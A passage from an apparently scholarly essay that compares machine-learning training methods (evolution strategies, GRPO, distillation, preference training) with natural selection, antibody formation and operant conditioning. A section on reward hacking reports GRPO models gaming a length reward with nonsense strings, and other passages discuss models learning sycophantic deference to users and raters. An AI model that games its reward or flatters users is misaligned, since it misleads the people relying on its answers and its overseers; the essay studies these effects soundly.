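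Averaging cancels most of the idle noise because that noise is unrelated to the scores. With 30 variants, the useful step is about √30, or 5.5, times as large as a typical idle one. With 1,000 variants, the ratio rises to about 32, whereas copying the winner raises it only to about 3.2. Like recombination, averaging breaks up chance associations between helpful and useless changes. The remaining noise is small for each parameter, but over billions of parameters it adds up to the long drift that Hoy and colleagues measured.

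Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, analyse a case in between, in which the engineer keeps all the variants and draws answers from each in proportion to a weight *w* based on its reward. If *p* is a variant's chance of answering a question correctly, this mixture beats the unweighted population by

*N* × Cov(*w*, *p*)

Each variant starts with a share of 1/*N*, so *Nw* is its fitness and the expression is the selection term of the Price equation. But the actual method replaces the mixture with one averaged network, whose outputs may differ from the mixture's. To prove that the update helps, Ba and colleagues must assume that the averaged network succeeds about as often as the mixture. In the Price equation, any difference between the two belongs in the transmission term.

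### Results with language models

Engineers long assumed that large networks would need enormous populations. A well-known 2017 study trained much smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues put its population at 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440, and both figures are far above 30.

In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models of up to 7 billion parameters using only two variants, once they stopped normalising the rewards. With normalisation, performance stalled or fell. This may be because the z-scores of two unequal rewards are always +1 and −1, so a lucky lead of one question moves the model as far as a large lead does.

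Training from scratch seems to need larger populations than fine-tuning. Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed to apply noise and trained a small language model with up to 1,048,576 variants per step. The model predicted text better than a transformer trained by backpropagation, with an error of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, but used about 180 times as much computing time. A population of two did much worse. Small populations may be enough for fine-tuning because the model already has most of the abilities it needs.

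Three groups have compared evolution strategies with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* uses Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO.

| Source | Model | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 14.8% | 37.3% |
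| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | The same | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | The same | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 23% | 35% |

On the Llama model, the two groups report similar results for evolution strategies but very different results for GRPO. A weak GRPO baseline may therefore explain much of the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues report for evolution strategies. It is safer to conclude that the two methods can reach similar accuracy.

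Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies by giving models up to 32 tries at each question and counting a success if any answer was right. After training on school mathematics, GRPO left the models worse than before at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons, although its average gain on a single try was larger than that of evolution strategies. Evolution strategies raised the average at 1, 16 and 32 tries. GRPO seems to make common correct answers more frequent and rarer ones less so, which leaves less variation for later training to act on.

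### Reward hacking and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. They rewarded a model only for how close the length of its answer was to that of the shortest correct answer. With little or no penalty for departing from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without any penalty and produced no such strings in any run.

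Their explanation is that evolution strategies improve the average reward across many noisy variants of a model, so a hack that works only at one exact parameter setting does badly. Suppose a hack scores 1.0, but only a fifth of its variants keep it and the rest score 0.5. The variants average 0.6, so evolution strategies would favor a parameter setting that scores 0.9 without hacking and whose variants average 0.85. The explanation is plausible but rests on one task and four runs per experimental setting. Averaging also wouldn't protect against a hack that survives noise, and the deference that Yao and colleagues found in every base model probably would survive it.

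Forgetting may be a drawback of evolution strategies. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, a model trained with evolution strategies on Countdown almost stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its score on an older test of common sense kept falling, eventually by about 10%. GRPO did not cause this decline. The decline is hard to explain as a tradeoff for better Countdown performance, because it continued after that performance had nearly stopped improving. It looks more like accumulated drift.

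Ba and colleagues dispute this. They found that a small set of the larger parameter changes accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and that other abilities mostly survive under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. If they are right, most of the drift is harmless noise in Buss and colleagues' sense.

### Selection among whole models

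In population-based training, several models train side by side by gradient descent, and at intervals a program replaces the worst with copies of the best, usually with altered settings. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, points out that the system's architect determines which models to copy, and that the models can't choose to replicate. This is still selection, just as it is when a farmer chooses which dairy cows to breed. The models vary, the better ones leave more copies, and the copies inherit their weights, so the process meets Lewontin's conditions.

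But selection may account for only a small part of the improvement. Suppose four models score 60, 62, 64 and 66%, and a copy of the best replaces the worst. The average rises from 63% to 64.5%. If gradient descent then improves each model by 5 points, the selection term is 1.5 points and the transmission term is 5 points.

Developers also select models less formally. Sarkar and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of one model by its score on a mathematics competition. A company might train ten chatbots and release the one that users rate highest. On average, the best of ten scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean rating. If ratings and agreement with the user have a correlation of 0.5 across the ten, the released model will be about 0.8 standard deviations more agreeable than average, even if none of the training runs rewarded agreement, so examining the reward function alone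 would not reveal the cause.

A single choice like this is culling. It becomes part of a longer evolutionary process if the company builds its next models from the one it kept. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, sets out what such lineages would need in order to be a Darwinian population:

- **Heredity:** descendants take over much of their parents' structure, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or data.
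- **Variation:** inherited modifications make lineages differ in which states of the world they can tell apart.
- **Selection:** the more successful a model is in use, the likelier developers are to keep it, copy it or train a successor from it. Success here means the performance of the whole model across its tasks.

Dalla Riva treats gradient descent as the development that leads from a parent model to its offspring, not as part of this process. Predicting how a population of lineages will change requires further assuming that a model's success does not depend on which rivals are around, that developers choose parents in proportion to fitness, and that the standard of success stays roughly the same. Dalla Riva considers these assumptions more plausible in the laboratory than in the commercial market, where rivals and users' demands keep changing.

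The laboratory version used very small language models that learned to predict program code. Each had a heritable recipe, a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of its training code contained brackets. The training examples had no labels showing whether the brackets balanced. The evaluation measured whether a model predicted valid code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models with a recipe of 0 predicted both about equally well, scoring −0.002, while a recipe of 0.1 gave 0.46 and a recipe of 1 gave 0.78. When Dalla Riva let the better models leave more descendants, the average recipe rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. In a second experiment, which did include labels for balanced brackets, it rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

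Bracket-rich recipes are an adaptation in this population by Sober's definition, because they spread by making models sensitive to valid code. Gradient descent produced that sensitivity in each model, but only the evaluation rewarded it directly. A trait can therefore be a byproduct of training within each run and still be the trait that developers select for between runs.

### Which biological process training resembles

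Dalla Riva's division of labour matches an older argument about which level of biology corresponds to training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) compares the human genome to the code that builds and trains a network, and learning within a lifetime to training. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers who write the code. He expects people to keep designing learning algorithms by hand, because these algorithms rest on simple principles and take a lot of compute to run, so they are poor targets for automated search.

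Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), adds that in evolution, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, while reproduction only slightly shifts the traits of the species. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in the abilities of AI, modelled on the jump in human abilities. Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which began to preserve part of what each generation had learned. Gradient descent does not lose learning between steps, because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

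The argument is strongest when it compares training to learning, because in both, one individual changes with experience and keeps the changes. It is less convincing about the starting point. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a discussion begun by CuriousApe11 (2023), Byrnes acknowledges a rival school, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. If evolution equips newborns with a great deal, then pretraining, which starts from random numbers, must also produce some of what evolution provides.

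The comparison of genome and code fits a network's architecture but not its weights, because a fine-tuned model starts with nearly everything its parent had learned, as if a child were born knowing its mother's trade. Pope's account of animals may also be too simple. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls it misleading about evolutionary history. Some songbirds learn their songs from older birds, so what an animal has learned isn't always lost when it dies.

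Putting engineers in evolution's place is only partly right. Byrnes calls their work intelligent design, but he also lists trial and error among their usual methods. Selection explains little of a recipe that engineers reasoned their way to, but much more of one they kept after trying fifty.

Defenders of the evolutionary comparison can reply that it still holds for some purposes. In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner suggests that evolution may be the better model for future systems that learn a lot about how to learn. Byrnes himself accepts that evolution fairly illustrates some general facts, such as that a system trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal. But a conclusion about one level may not hold at the other. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* describes networks whose starting weights evolve according to how well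 the networks perform after learning. A reviewer notes that these networks learn very differently from those trained by gradient descent or a genetic algorithm alone.

Training could still be selection even if it corresponds to learning within a lifetime, because some psychologists hold that such learning is itself a selection process. The question is easier to settle for lineages of models, because a developer's records can show which candidates existed, which ones the company dropped and what scores it used to choose. Biologists rarely have such complete records.

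## Learning from correct answers and learning from rewards

A learner can improve by copying a correct answer it is given, or by producing its own answers and keeping those that work. Only the second looks like selection, so whether learning within a lifetime counts as selection depends partly on whether the learner is given correct answers. Immunologists in the 1950s had to choose between the same two kinds of explanation, and their dispute illustrates the difference clearly.

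### Moulded antibodies and ready-made ones

Jerne's *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955) described one of the two leading views of the time, the antigen-template theory, which the chemist Linus Pauling had helped develop. On this theory, an antibody takes its shape from the antigen, the substance that provokes the immune response, so a cell can make the right antibody only while it has the antigen as a template.

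The theory was plausible because animals make specific antibodies even against artificial substances, which none of their ancestors can have met. *The Immune System*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, quotes a historian's explanation that there seemed to be too many antibodies for animals to inherit them all. The theory didn't require them to, because each new substance would act as a mould for its own antibody.

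In Jerne's theory, the blood already contains a few antibodies against every antigen the animal can respond to, according to a statement Immunopaedia quotes from his 1955 paper. Darden and Cain report that he later listed three mechanisms such a theory needs. One makes antibodies of every shape at random before any antigen arrives, another removes those that would attack the body itself, and the last promotes those that best fit the antigen.

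In the template theory, the antigen supplies the antibody's shape, whereas in Jerne's theory it affects only which existing shapes become common. Jerne therefore concluded that an animal cannot respond to an antigen unless it has already made a matching antibody. Selection also explains immune memory more easily. The extra cells remain after the infection, so the body responds faster next time, but an antigen that has left the body can't shape new antibodies. In 1967 Jerne applied the contrast to the brain in an essay called *Antibodies and Learning: Selection versus Instruction*.

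### What "blind" means

The psychologist Donald Campbell had already made a similar proposal about thought in 1960. He argued that creative thinking, like other ways of gaining knowledge, works by "blind variation and selective retention", meaning that people try out ideas without knowing which will succeed and keep the ones that do. According to *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of Cziko's book, Campbell's proposal opposed the view that the mind passively absorbs knowledge from experience.

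Campbell never defined "blind" precisely. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, notes that Campbell gave examples and a few criteria, and later tried the word "unjustified" instead. Simonton also admits that he wrongly equated "blind" with "random" in his earlier work.

Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings of "blind" variation. Variation is *random* if every variant is equally likely, *unjustified* if nobody knows in advance which variants are worthwhile, and *undirected* if a variant's chance of appearing does not depend on whether it would be useful. Biologists use the third meaning, which is also the safest one to use here.

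Variation is directed only if it is biased toward successful variants because they are successful. Kronfeldner quotes a definition by Sober, in which *u* is the probability of a mutation from *A* to *a* and *v* is the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if *u* is greater than *v* because *a* is fitter than *A*. Suppose ultraviolet light doubles the rate of a mutation that protects bacteria from an antibiotic. If it does so whether or not the drug is present, the mutation is still blind. The mutation would be directed if the drug's presence made it more likely because it protects against the drug.

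Kronfeldner describes a scale of "coupling" between the causes of variation and the causes of selection, from zero to 100%. Variation is undirected only at zero coupling, but it is unjustified at any level below 100%. If "blind" means "unjustified", the word Campbell later used, then nearly all human thinking is blind, including an expert's educated guesses.

Simonton prefers a graded measure of "sightedness". He multiplies an idea's initial probability, its usefulness and the thinker's prior knowledge of that usefulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A solution the thinker already knows to be right scores 1. A perfect solution scores 0.25 if its initial probability was 0.5 and the thinker had only a hunch that it would work, also rated 0.5.

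### Correct words and scores

The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make a related distinction in machine learning between instructive feedback, which gives the correct action whatever the learner did, and evaluative feedback, which only scores the action the learner took. *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026), a set of course slides that follows their textbook, describes reinforcement learning as trial and error with only evaluative feedback. The "bandit" is a slot machine with several levers. If you pull the third lever and win four coins, you don't know whether the seventh would have paid ten. You have to try it to find out, so a learner with only evaluative feedback must vary its actions.

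Pretraining supplies instructive feedback, meaning that it shows the model the correct answer whether or not the model has given one. Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of Australia is", and gives Sydney a probability of 70%, Canberra 20% and Melbourne 10%. The text continues with "Canberra". Gradient descent then pushes up the score that determines Canberra's probability with a strength of 0.8, and pushes down Sydney's score with a strength of 0.7 and Melbourne's with 0.1. Each strength is the difference between the target, which is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the others, and the current probability.

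In reward-based training, the model must produce an answer before a reward can favour it, as with Jerne's antibodies. If the model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital and scores zero, the score doesn't identify the right city. If Canberra's probability is only 0.1%, eight answers will all miss it 99.2% of the time, and under GRPO a group of eight zeros changes nothing. Pretraining would push Canberra up with a strength of 0.999, which is harder than if Canberra were more probable.

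Pretraining resembles instruction more closely than selection, at least for outputs. It can also be described as selection, since "Canberra" was already among the model's possible words and the text picked it out. The Price equation allows this description if we count the possible words as the population. But Jerne's antibodies were in the blood before the antigen came, while a word with a probability of 20% is only something the model might produce. Neither the text nor the score specifies what the weights should be, and in both cases backpropagation calculates how to change them.

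If the chatbot's base model defers because the people who wrote its training text did, then deference spread because it helped to predict their words, regardless of its effect on users. If raters later reward agreement, deference spreads partly because of its effect on the raters.

### Methods that mix the two

Many training methods combine features of both. It helps to separate where the answers come from and what the feedback adds.

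| Method | Who writes the answers? | What does the feedback supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people | The next word |
| Reward-based training | The model | A score for each answer |
| Imitating its own best answers | The model | A score, then the words of the answers kept |
| Training on preference pairs | The model, other models or people | Which of two answers is better |
| Imitating a stronger model | The stronger model | The next word, or a probability for every possible word |

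To train a model on its own best answers, an engineer has it answer each question several times, discards the answers that fail a test, and trains it on the rest as if they were ordinary text. Suppose 10% of the answers are correct and use a short method, 30% are correct and use a long method, and 60% are wrong. A model that imitated the remaining answers perfectly would use the short method 25% of the time and the long method 75% of the time. Each method would be 2.5 times as common as before, and the model would no longer give wrong answers.

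The last step by itself is instruction, and the update would be the same if a person had written those answers. But the cycle as a whole is selection, because the model produced the variants and the test determined which were kept, so the formula for the update is not enough to classify it.

Preference pairs are harder to classify. In direct preference optimisation, a common method that uses them, each example contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The feedback is evaluative because it ranks the answers, and both may be wrong. If the model wrote both, they are competing variants. But engineers often collect the pairs in advance, and after some training the model might no longer write either answer.

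If other models wrote the pair of answers, the student has not tried either answer itself. It receives one example to copy and one to avoid, which is closer to instruction than to selection. This seems to describe the experiment by Blank, Ying and colleagues, in which sycophantic agreement passed to a student from the models that wrote its preference data. That is some reason to say that the student copied the agreement, and to look for any selection in the history of those models or in the choice of preferred answers.

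A student model that imitates a stronger teacher model receives fuller instruction than pretraining gives, because the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, such as 95% for Canberra and 4% for Sydney. But the teacher may have acquired its habits through reward. A habit can therefore spread by selection in the teacher and then pass to the student by instruction, and only the teacher's training history would show why the habit exists.

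In another version, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each word. The student's choices then determine which passages the teacher corrects, but the corrections are still instructive.

### Whether selection needs blind variation

A trained model responds to the same question that the scorer judges its answer against, so its answers are not blind guesses, and good ones are more likely than bad ones from the start. Critics made much the same objection to Campbell, arguing that the problems scientists want to solve guide their ideas.

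Kronfeldner agrees with the critics that guided thought is not blind. She argues that an analogy with evolution has to use the biologists' own concept of blindness, because otherwise its defenders can define "blind" so that the analogy succeeds. Modern biologists broadly agree that mutation is undirected. This also makes good fit stronger evidence of past selection than it would be if variants could arrive already fitted to the task.

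Directed variation doesn't necessarily rule out selection. *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that neither Darwin's summary of his theory nor Lewontin's requires random variation. Kronfeldner agrees and adds that Darwin relied partly on directed variation. On her account, selection still plays a role under partial coupling and becomes superfluous only under total coupling. Darden and Cain's scheme requires that variants exist but doesn't specify how they arise. *The trial-and-error method* likewise argues that theories of trial and error assume blindness but don't really use that assumption.

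Godfrey-Smith's view that selection explains less when variation is directed seems right, and in simple cases we can calculate how much less. Suppose blind guessing finds the right answer once in 1,000 tries, a pretrained model finds it 80% of the time, and reward raises this to 90%. The whole improvement is a factor of 900, or 9.8 doublings. Pretraining accounts for 9.6 of them and reward for about 0.17, less than 2% of the total. If the pretrained model had been no better than blind guessing, reward would have accounted for the whole improvement.

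Even if selection contributes little in one round, over many rounds it can help produce answers that the original model would hardly ever have given, for the same reason that repeated selection can help to build an eye. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It produces the whole solution once in 1,000 tries. If rewarding the separate steps raises the success rate for each to 90%, the model produces the whole solution 73% of the time.

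The second round starts with a bias towards good steps, but this doesn't make it directed in the biologists' sense. Kronfeldner distinguishes a bias left by past selection from one that the current environment produces directly.

Campbell's bolder reply to his critics was that guidance itself comes from earlier selection. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue that a process can regularly satisfy some requirement only through luck, selection or prior guidance, and that prior guidance must itself come from luck or selection. *The Principle of Blind Variation* takes the same position. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post about Campbell's views, quotes his discussion of the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program. The program kept any change that made a formula more similar to its target. Campbell treated this rule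 as knowledge already gained, and thought that new discoveries had to come from blind search in the space that remained.

By analogy, pretraining narrows the space to plausible answers, and the model searches that space blindly. But the model learned which answers are plausible through instruction. A defender of Campbell could trace the training text back to human trial and error, but that selection acted on people's ideas, so we can't use it to tell which of the model's habits its own training favoured. *Universal Selection Theory* suggests testing Campbell's hypothesis by looking for processes that produce adapted complexity without selection. Pretraining looks like a good candidate.

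Variation can also be directed towards one trait that a scorer rewards and blind to another. Suppose raters reward correct answers but also slightly prefer bullet points. A base model's answers are already biased towards correctness, but how often it uses bullet points doesn't depend on what these raters prefer. Selection may therefore explain little of the final model's accuracy but nearly all of the increase in bullet points. If the prompt describes the raters' preferences, however, a capable model may use bullet points because the raters prefer them, and then this variation is directed too.

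Plain gradient descent on a single network is close to total coupling, since the error determines the direction of every step. But it fails to count as selection because it has no competing variants, not because its steps are directed.

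## Operant conditioning as selection by consequences

A hungry rat in a box with a lever does many different things, whereas a network trained by plain gradient descent has no competing variants. Only pressing the lever brings the rat food, and in his 1981 essay *Selection by Consequences*, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that the food selects pressing as the environment selects organisms. On his view, the rat presses now because food followed its earlier presses, much as the moths are black because birds ate the white ones. He thought the same causal principle operated in natural selection, in the conditioning of individual animals and in the evolution of cultures. Killeen (2017), in *The non-Darwinian evolution of behavers and behaviors*, quotes Skinner's claim that this principle replaces the kind of causal explanation used in classical mechanics.

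An experimenter can also use food to change a response gradually, a procedure called shaping. If a rat gets food only after its strongest presses, strong presses become more common and the average force rises. Catania (2001), in *Three Types of Selection and Three Centuries*, compares this to the breeding of livestock. He adds that parents who always wait before attending to a crying child may unintentionally shape louder and more annoying cries.

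### What varies and what gets copied

Skinner sorted responses by their effects, so he would count a lever press with the left paw and one with the right as the same response. If a rat keeps using its left paw, that habit is not an adaptation for getting food, whether we sort responses by effect or by movement. If we sort by effect, pressing competes with sniffing, and the left paw is only a feature of some presses. If we sort by movement, left-paw and right-paw presses compete, but they earn the same amount of food.

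It is harder to say what gets copied. A lever press ends in a moment and has no offspring, and only the rat remains until the next press. According to *A general account of selection*, the interactions that matter mostly involve parts of the world outside the animal, such as the lever and the food, and they change its nervous system. Those changes presumably store the response between presses, if anything does.

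Hull, Langman and Glenn made a weaker claim than Skinner had. *Operant Learning and Selectionism*, a commentary on their paper, quotes them as saying that the elements of operant selection are "analogous to (not the same as)" those of gene-based evolution. In a later response to critics, Hull and Glenn still treated operant learning as selection but conceded that it was a harder case.

A large part of the difficulty is the lack of copying. *Do operant behaviors replicate?* (2001) argues that operant conditioning is not selection as Hull, Langman and Glenn define it, because their definition requires things that reproduce and form lineages, and operant behaviours do not reproduce. Another commentary, *Selection*, observes that genes code for the history of a species, but no known process codes for the history of an animal's behaviour in the same way. Neuroscience offers candidates, but their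 status is unclear.

### Recurrence instead of replication

Baum, in *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, avoids the problem by dropping the requirement of copying. He argues that an evolutionary process needs three things:

- **Variation:** there is a pool of variants that can replace one another, such as different ways of getting the same job done.
- **Recurrence:** each type tends to come back, though not always in exactly the same form.
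- **Selection:** some types come back more often than others because of their effects on the environment.

A type can recur through the copying of DNA or through repetition, as when a pigeon pecks a key again and again. Behaviors compete for an animal's limited time, so a rat that spends more of the day pressing a lever must spend less of it on something else.

Baum also applies this to patterns of behaviour that extend over months. A good diet is more beneficial in the long run than a series of ice cream sundaes, but each sundae is rewarding immediately. He compares selection of these longer patterns to selection between groups of organisms, which is weak when members move freely from one group to another. In both cases, what happens to the smaller units can undermine the larger one.

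Nobody knows exactly how the nervous system makes a response recur, but Baum does not consider this a serious objection, because Darwin knew nothing of modern genetics either. *Selection in operant learning may fit a general model* (2001) likewise says that the process of operant learning is well understood although its mechanism is not.

The comparison with Darwin is only partly convincing. Darwin did not know why foals resemble their mothers, but he could find out which mare a foal came from. Nobody can tell which of a rat's lever presses yesterday produced a press today. Even a complete record of the rat's brain might not show this, because many presses may have changed the same connections. Baum's account therefore fits Darden and Cain's "selection", which doesn't require offspring, better than it fits Lewontin's conditions.

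Recurrence is also a weak requirement. If waves wash the small stones off a beach and leave the large ones, the large ones are there again every morning, so the waves would count as selecting them unless staying in place doesn't count as recurring.

### Stimuli, directed change and transfer

Critics of the 2001 paper complained that it leaves out stimuli. If pressing brings food only while a light is on, a rat soon learns to press only then, and an account that mentions only responses and food can't explain why. Selectionists have a good reply. Catania includes the stimulus in the definition of the response, so only pressing in the light survives. Baum treats stimuli as one of the things that make a response recur. In effect, the rat has separate pools of behaviour for light and dark, as a species may have separate populations in two habitats.

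The reply doesn't extend to classical conditioning. A dog that hears a bell before every meal begins to salivate at the bell, but it gets the meal whether it salivates or not, so salivating was not selected for bringing the meal. Selection by consequences therefore accounts for at most one kind of learning.

In *Is operant selectionism coherent?*, Tonneau and Sokolowski (2001) doubt that the analysis by Hull, Langman and Glenn is a genuine selection model. One reason for doubt is that reinforcement changes the animal. The drug in the flask kills some bacteria and leaves the resistant ones as they were, whereas the food in the box alters the rat so that it behaves differently. The rat's change looks like Levins and Lewontin's transformational change.

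A selectionist can reply that the population consists of responses, not rats. Pressing can become more probable and sniffing less probable without either response changing. But a rat with a 30% chance of pressing either presses or doesn't, and food can follow only what it does. The individual responses therefore differ in their effects, while the probabilities retain the result. Hull separates these roles as interactor and replicator, but Baum thinks the distinction disappears in individual operant behaviour, and he keeps only a looser parallel with genes.

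Killeen questions how much consequences explain about behaviour, though he does not deny that they shape it. He starts from microbes, which take up genes from unrelated neighbours. He cites Dagan and colleagues, who analysed 181 microbial genomes and found that at least 80% of the genes in each had moved between lineages at some point. A bacterium can therefore acquire resistance to a drug that its ancestors were never exposed to. Killeen sees a parallel in human culture, where people adopt tattoos, slang and beliefs from those around them. Consequences may explain why someone keeps doing these things, but not why they started.

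The same is true of natural selection, which did not give Lewens's fox its wings but can explain why most foxes later had them. Transfer supplies new variants, and consequences can still affect which ones last. Killeen describes an experiment in which Morgan and colleagues taught people to strike flakes from flint. Strikes were more than three times as likely to succeed with spoken instruction as with none, but the groups no longer differed after the skill had passed through five generations of learners. Killeen concludes that teaching needs practice to stay effective.

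His evidence is weaker for a single animal. A rat alone in a box has no neighbour to imitate, though parts of its existing responses may combine into new ones. Killeen also recalls an apparent counterexample to selection by consequences. He trained monkeys to press a lever whose only obvious consequence was an occasional painful shock, and they kept pressing. He adds in a footnote that a period of safety followed each shock, and that his research showed this safety maintained the pressing.

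### McDowell's population of potential behaviours

Verbal arguments leave it unclear whether a process of selection would produce the behaviour that animals actually show. The psychologist Jack McDowell tested this by simulating one. As his laboratory at Emory University describes it, the model has three rules, for selection, reproduction and mutation, and represents each potential behaviour as ten binary digits. One cycle works like this:

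1. The program holds a population of 100 potential behaviours, each a number from 0 to 1,023. A certain range, say 471 to 511, counts as pressing the lever.
2. It picks one behaviour at random, and the virtual animal performs it.
3. If the behaviour earns food, the program picks parents from the population, favouring those whose numbers are close to the one performed. If there is no food, it picks parents at random.
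4. Each pair of parents produces a child that takes each of its ten digits from one parent or the other.
5. The program changes a digit in some of the children, and the children replace the old population.

Suppose the animal performs behaviour 490 and receives food. Behaviours 480 and 500 are then likely to become parents. In binary they are 0111100000 and 0111110100, which differ in only two digits, so their child will be 480, 484, 496 or 500, all of which are presses. A mutation in the last digit of 480 gives 481, which is still a press, but a mutation in the first digit gives 992, which is not.

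This population clearly meets Lewontin's conditions, because its members vary, reproduce at different rates and resemble their parents. Unlike a moth, though, a behaviour can become a parent because a different member of the population was reinforced. The animal did not perform behaviour 500, but that behaviour becomes a parent because it resembles one that was reinforced.

McDowell judged the model by the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed about 60 years ago. As *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* explains, it states that an animal divides its responses among its options in the same proportions as the reinforcement it gets from them. Most studies, however, find undermatching, meaning that the animal chooses the better option less often than the law predicts. If *B* is the number of responses on each lever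 and *R* is the amount of reinforcement from it, an exponent *a* below 1 describes this:

*B*₁/*B*₂ = (*R*₁/*R*₂)^*a*

Herrnstein also derived a version for a single lever by assuming that everything else the animal does earns some reinforcement too. *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* gives it as

*B* = *kR*/(*R* + *R*ₑ)

where *k* is the highest possible response rate and *R*ₑ is the reinforcement from other activities. If *k* is 100 presses a minute and *R*ₑ is worth 20 pellets an hour, a rat that earns 20 pellets an hour should press 50 times a minute. At 60 pellets it should press 75 times, and at 180 pellets 90 times.

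The first simulations, in 2004, closely followed this curve. *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior* reports that under certain conditions, the simulations also agreed with earlier results from rats. McDowell and Caron (2007), in *Undermatching is an emergent property of selection by consequences*, then fitted a version of the curve with an exponent on the rate of reinforcement. The exponent ranged from about 1.0 down to 0.83, compared with about 0.80 in live animals. An exponent below 1 is called undermatching, and it isn't written into any of the model's rules. If the left of two levers supplies four times as much food as the right, an exponent of 1 means that 80% of presses go to the left lever, 0.83 means 76% and 0.80 means 75%.

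In *Selection Dynamics in Joint Matching to Rate and Magnitude of Reinforcement*, McDowell, Popa and Calvin (2012) varied both how often food came and how much came each time. The exponents were 0.83 for rate and 0.68 for amount, so doubling the rate of food on one lever would multiply the ratio of responses by 1.78, and doubling the amount would multiply it by 1.60.

The model resembles live animals less closely when conditions change. Chi, in *Monkey See Computer Do*, compared it with two rhesus monkeys as the payoffs switched without warning between 33 pairs of schedules. The fitted matching parameters were similar, but the virtual animals adapted to the switches faster than the monkeys did. The original model also could not behave differently under different stimuli, an ability that Berg (2011) tried to add in *Implementation of Stimulus Control in a Computational Model*.

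Kulubekova (2012), in *Computational Model of Selection by Consequences*, regards the results of another test of the model as strong evidence for the selectionist account. The results do show that selection can produce realistic behaviour from simple rules, but other processes can also produce matching. Borgstede, in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, cites arguments that an animal maximising its rate of reinforcement would also match on some common two-lever schedules. Nobody has observed a population of 100 potential behaviours in a rat, and the model's fit to the matching law doesn't establish whether one exists.

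### Reinforcement and the Price equation

The Price equation could describe conditioning without a simulated population, but only if we can match offspring to parents. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, points out that in operant learning it is unclear what the parent and offspring sets are and how to connect them.

The same change in behavior can be attributed entirely to selection or entirely to transmission, depending on which earlier responses count as the parents of later ones. Suppose a rat makes three presses one day, with forces of 10, 20 and 30 grams, and only the strongest brings food. The next day it makes three presses of 20, 30 and 40 grams, so the average has risen from 20 to 30. If all three later presses are offspring of the one that earned food, their average equals their parent's force, and the whole rise is selection. If each later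 press is instead the offspring of the press in the same position the day before, every parent has one offspring that is 10 grams stronger, and the whole rise is transmission.

In *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, Borgstede and Eggert (2021) avoid having to match responses to one another by making the animal the unit. A surviving animal counts as its own offspring. Any change in its behaviour during its life then belongs to the transmission term of the ordinary Price equation, and Borgstede and Eggert apply the equation a second time inside that term. An animal has only one evolutionary fitness, so they replace fitness at this level with something that predicts it, such as food. The result is what they call the covariance-based law of effect:

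*w*Δ*b* = *β* × Cov(*p*, *b*) + *δ*

Here *b* is how much of a behaviour the animal shows in each of a series of episodes, *p* is the fitness predictor, and *β* is how much fitness rises with each unit of *p* across the population. *w* is the animal's own fitness, and *δ* stands for every other cause of change.

Suppose a bird visits a bush on three mornings, stays for 2, 4 and 6 minutes, and finds 1, 2 and 3 berries. The covariance between time and berries is 1.33. If *w* is 1, *β* is 0.3 and *δ* is zero, the average visit should become 0.4 minutes longer. If the bird found pebbles instead, *β* would presumably be zero and its visits would not change. They would also not change if the number of berries were unrelated to how long it stayed, because the covariance would be zero.

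The theory gives a reason why food reinforces behaviour and pebbles do not. Borgstede and Eggert also use it to explain matching, as well as blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new signal for food because an old signal already predicts it. But the Price equation alone doesn't imply that a bird will respond to the covariance. Borgstede and Eggert have to assume that animals use fitness predictors in this way, and *δ* can absorb any error in that assumption. The law therefore needs experimental support, unlike a mathematical identity.

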